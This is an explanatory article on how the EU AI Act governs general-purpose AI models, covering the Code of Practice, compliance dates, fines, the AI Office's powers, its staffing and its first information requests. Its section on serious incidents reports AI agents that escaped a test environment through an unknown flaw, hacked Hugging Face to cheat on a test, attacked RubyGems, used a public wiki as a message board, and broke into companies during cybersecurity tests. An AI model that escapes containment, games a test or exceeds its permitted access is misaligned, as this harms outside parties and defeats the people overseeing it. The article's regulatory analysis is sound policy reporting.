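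Outside evaluation is more contentious. When the third draft came out in March 2025, technology industry bodies complained that "serious issues remain", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. They objected to the provisions on copyright and transparency and to "burdensome" external risk assessments. The experts kept outside evaluation in the final text. Critics can point to it as a specific measure that the Act does not require, since the Act requires adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must carry it out.

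The Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for opt-outs. The Code adds a complaints contact and measures against infringing output, which the Act does not mention. Companies that see the Code's copyright chapter as over-reach could point to these additions, although a policy that ignored what the model produces would be rather incomplete. Rightsholders have a strong interest in the details. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, from a network of European museums, describes the copyright policy requirement as particularly relevant to the cultural sector, because developers use cultural content for training.

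The Code can also make a duty easier to meet, such as documenting a model's energy consumption, which has no official measurement method yet. The Code's documentation form has a field for energy use in training and inference (running the model after training).

A signatory that doesn't know how much energy it used for training commits to estimating it. For example, if it trained a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips that each drew one kilowatt, including cooling, the estimate would be 14.4 million kilowatt-hours. A company that rents computing power may not know what hardware it used or how much power the hardware drew, and would then only have to record what information is missing.

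The AI Office then makes its own estimate from the scientific literature, early results of a Commission study on energy-efficient AI, and advice from its scientific panel. The Act has no such fallback for a provider that can neither measure nor estimate the figure. A signatory in that position can still complete its documentation in an accepted way, while a non-signatory would have to persuade the AI Office that it had good reason to leave the figure out.

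### How voluntary the Code is

Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Some of the extra work for non-signatories comes from the Act itself, because Article 53(4) requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission added the suggested gap analysis and the warning about more frequent requests.

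The warning has a reasonable explanation. Officials can check companies that use the same form and list of measures more quickly than a company with its own system. They would naturally ask that company more questions, which need not be a punishment. But the Commission plainly also wants companies to sign, and its page on the Code advertises the benefits. Between April and August 2026, it expanded the page's promise of "more legal certainty" to "more legal certainty and trust".

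Lawyers and researchers have noticed the pressure to sign. Bristows concluded that not signing "may be more trouble than it's worth". Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that if the AI Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently, other companies will have a tangible incentive to sign, and Meta will have to choose between accepting the Code and facing heavier scrutiny. He also says the unit overseeing the most advanced models is small, which limits how much extra scrutiny it can deliver. Not everyone thinks the pressure is excessive. UGGC Avocats calls it regrettable "in a way" that the Code is voluntary, and Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) presents the Code as valuable for global governance.

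So far, Meta has not signed despite the pressure. A large company can afford to write a gap analysis and answer more letters. A small provider has less freedom to choose, because designing and defending its own approach could easily cost more than following the Code.

The gap analysis also limits what a company gains by refusing to sign the Code. A provider that rejects the Code because some measures go beyond the Act is still expected to compare its own measures with them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act requires less, since a non-signatory has to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the chapters.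 If the AI Office judges alternatives by how closely they match the Code, companies that refused to sign will end up following most of it.

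## When the rules apply and how they are enforced

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. If a model was on the EU market before August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates when it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. The August 2026 copy of the Commission's FAQ lists the new high-risk dates and keeps the 2027 deadline for older models. WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, also describes the start of enforcement as unaffected.

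| Rules | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over these providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
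| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### New releases of old models

The 2027 date can also apply to releases that companies market as new models. In the FAQ, the European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider has trained a version much further and given it a new name. The Commission explains that it is currently hard to say which changes should count as creating a new model, so it chose this rule to give companies legal certainty. It adds that the transitional period may therefore still apply to a release "happening now".

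Suppose a developer finished a large pre-training run in early 2025 and put the first version of the model on the EU market that May. In October 2026, it releases two products, Alder and Birch. Alder comes from the 2025 run, with extensive post-training (later training that refines a model's skills and behaviour), while Birch comes from a new pre-training run in 2026.

Alder is legally the same model as the May 2025 version, so the developer has until 2 August 2027 to produce its documentation and training summary. For Birch, the developer needs both at release, and the AI Office can ask for the documentation straight away. If Birch took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the developer also had to notify the Commission. Alder's deadline depends on when the developer first put a version of it on the market, not on when the developer trained it or whether it is more capable than Birch. If the developer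 had released nothing from the 2025 training run until September 2025, Alder would have no transitional period.

Customers and rightsholders would see only two products launched in the same month. The Commission concedes that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public details about its training. For example, an outsider can't tell from the name or release date of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, which pre-training run it comes from or when OpenAI first sold a version from that run in the EU. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that providers work out which of their models have until 2027 to comply and document the basis for their analysis.

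The rule gives developers some reason to keep building on an old pre-training run until August 2027. The advantage is limited because further training adds to a model's cumulative compute and can take it over the systemic-risk threshold. A developer competing at the frontier also probably can't put off new pre-training for two years.

### The promises for the first year

In July 2025, large European companies, including Mistral, called for the Act to be paused, and the Commission publicly refused. That month, it also promised to be lenient with companies that signed the Code of Practice but could not implement all of it at once. In the Q&A on the Code, it wrote that it "will not" consider such signatories to be in breach, but in the Q&A on signing, it wrote "not necessarily".

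The Commission had no power to fine anyone before August 2026, so the difference between "will not" and "not necessarily" matters mainly after that date. A signatory that took until September 2026 to finish its risk assessments could cite "will not" as a fairly clear assurance about the earlier delay. "Not necessarily" lets the Commission decide case by case. Neither answer is binding, and a careful company would have based its plans on the weaker one.

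The FAQ contains a third version, in which the Commission accepts that some providers may be unable to implement the Code's measures, "or similarly adequate means", by August 2025. It will consider providers that at first fall short of the Code's commitments to be acting in good faith. This seems to extend some leniency to companies that did not sign the Code. But the Commission limits the leniency to the more complex duties. It writes that notifying it of a model with systemic risk is straightforward and that providers should do so "without any further delay". It also expected them to report proactively and encouraged close informal cooperation while they were still training such models.

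Companies that had wanted a pause therefore got a lenient first year, mostly because the Act had included a year without enforcement from the start. The delay they did win, through the Omnibus, was for high-risk systems.

### Powers and fines

The Commission's powers over providers are in four articles of the Act, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, summarises for software developers:

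- Article 91 allows it to request documents and information.
- Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, or have others do so, and to demand access for this purpose.
- Article 93 allows it to order a provider to comply, to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 allows it to impose fines.

Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding. It can fine providers for breaching their duties, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request, or for refusing access to a model.

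The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For example, 3% of a €400 million turnover is only €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million. In its 2026 answer on enforcement, the European Commission mentions only the 3%, so a small provider that relied on the answer would underestimate its maximum fine. Some news reports give a higher maximum, such as the 7% of turnover in Foo's Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but that rate is for other violations of the Act.

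The Commission plans to begin with technical compliance dialogues, which its 2026 answer calls "a first tool of choice". In these informal exchanges, AI Office staff and a provider discuss whether and how the provider meets its duties. The Office had been holding them since 2025, and they will continue in August, when they may intensify. The Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient.

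When enforcement began, the European Commission announced two other ways for the Office to get information: a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a separate channel for companies that want to report a provider whose model they build on. The whistleblower tool could help the Office check claims about the 2027 date, since people who worked on a model are likely to know which pre-training run it came from.

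### The first formal requests

The AI Office used its formal powers within weeks, sending its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He considers their title, "Simple request for information", misleading because they were not that simple. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler says the Office had been very cooperative until then, and he takes the requests as a sign that it expects providers to have used the first year to prepare.

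Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models against theft, whether by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

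The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not replied to its informal questions. A company whose models were all on the market before August 2025 could answer that it has until 2027 to publish a summary, but it might then have to show the AI Office how its current releases were developed from those models.

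Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive a safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This fits the 2026 answer, since the Office used formal requests where it had no working dialogue. If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and Euractiv reports that a company that ignores both risks a fine.

### Serious incidents and the AI agents

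Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission borrows its definition of a serious incident from the Act's rules for AI systems, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission adds cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model parameters.

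An attack on a developer's servers clearly fits this description, but it is less obvious that an attack by the model itself on another company does. This became a practical question on 16 July 2026, when the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing them internally. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, they broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during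 cybersecurity tests.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. Foo quotes one as saying that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". The accounts may both be true if OpenAI told the Commission between 16 and 21 July, when the attack was public but OpenAI's part in it was not. Benifei's complaint is weaker if OpenAI did report, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that it disclosed the events to the AI Office. They consider this incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be.

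Two further cases came to light in September, and OpenAI handled them differently. On 5 September, it confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and it filed an incident report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen considers the date important because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly.

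On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about the attack but had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. The Commission has a template for such reports and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

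Regnier's tone on 11 September was much sharper than the FAQ's. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. At that point, the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

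By October, the AI Office had sent information requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent them after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post retelling the Euronews report on the investigation. The Commission had described this sequence in its 2026 answer, with formal powers following when dialogue falls short.

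According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In late November, the Commission was still gathering information, and its requests had not led to any publicly reported order or fine.

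One reason for caution may be that the companies could rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model is on the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a test that was meant to be contained. OpenAI could invoke the exemption more easily for its unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawmakers and legal experts are already discussing whether to amend the law.

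### Staffing and pace

Critics mostly find enforcement too slow. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing technology. Voss is an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as party politics. The same newsletter summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found the Act had gone from a blueprint to a "cautionary tale", held back by worries about competitiveness and a lack of staff and money.

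Published staff numbers for the AI safety team range from 36 to about 40, depending on the date and the source. A Commission official gave the most detailed figures to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. If all 38 went to these two teams, the teams would have 110 staff in total. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

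Funding more posts would only partly solve the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office's recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in this one.

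Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that because of the shortage, the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She also said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, was also impatient and described Europe's response to the Hugging Face incident as "silence". Businesses do not all want less enforcement, since many smaller ones depend on models that they cannot inspect themselves.

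The large developers have said less in public about enforcement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests in August. The legal publication WSGR Data Advisor says the Office's use of its powers is difficult to predict. It advises providers to decide in advance who will answer a request and who will check the answer, because an inaccurate one can itself lead to a fine. The Commission also faces political pressure from the United States, where President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google under a different law.

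The Commission has responded to both sides. Before enforcement began, an official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. By October, Virkkunen was stressing that the Office had started enforcing the rules and that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps".

That did not satisfy Pour Demain and the other organisations behind an open letter to EU leaders in November. They want the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute and test results. The AI Office would need the same capacity to check a provider's claim that its latest release legally counts as a model from before August 2025.
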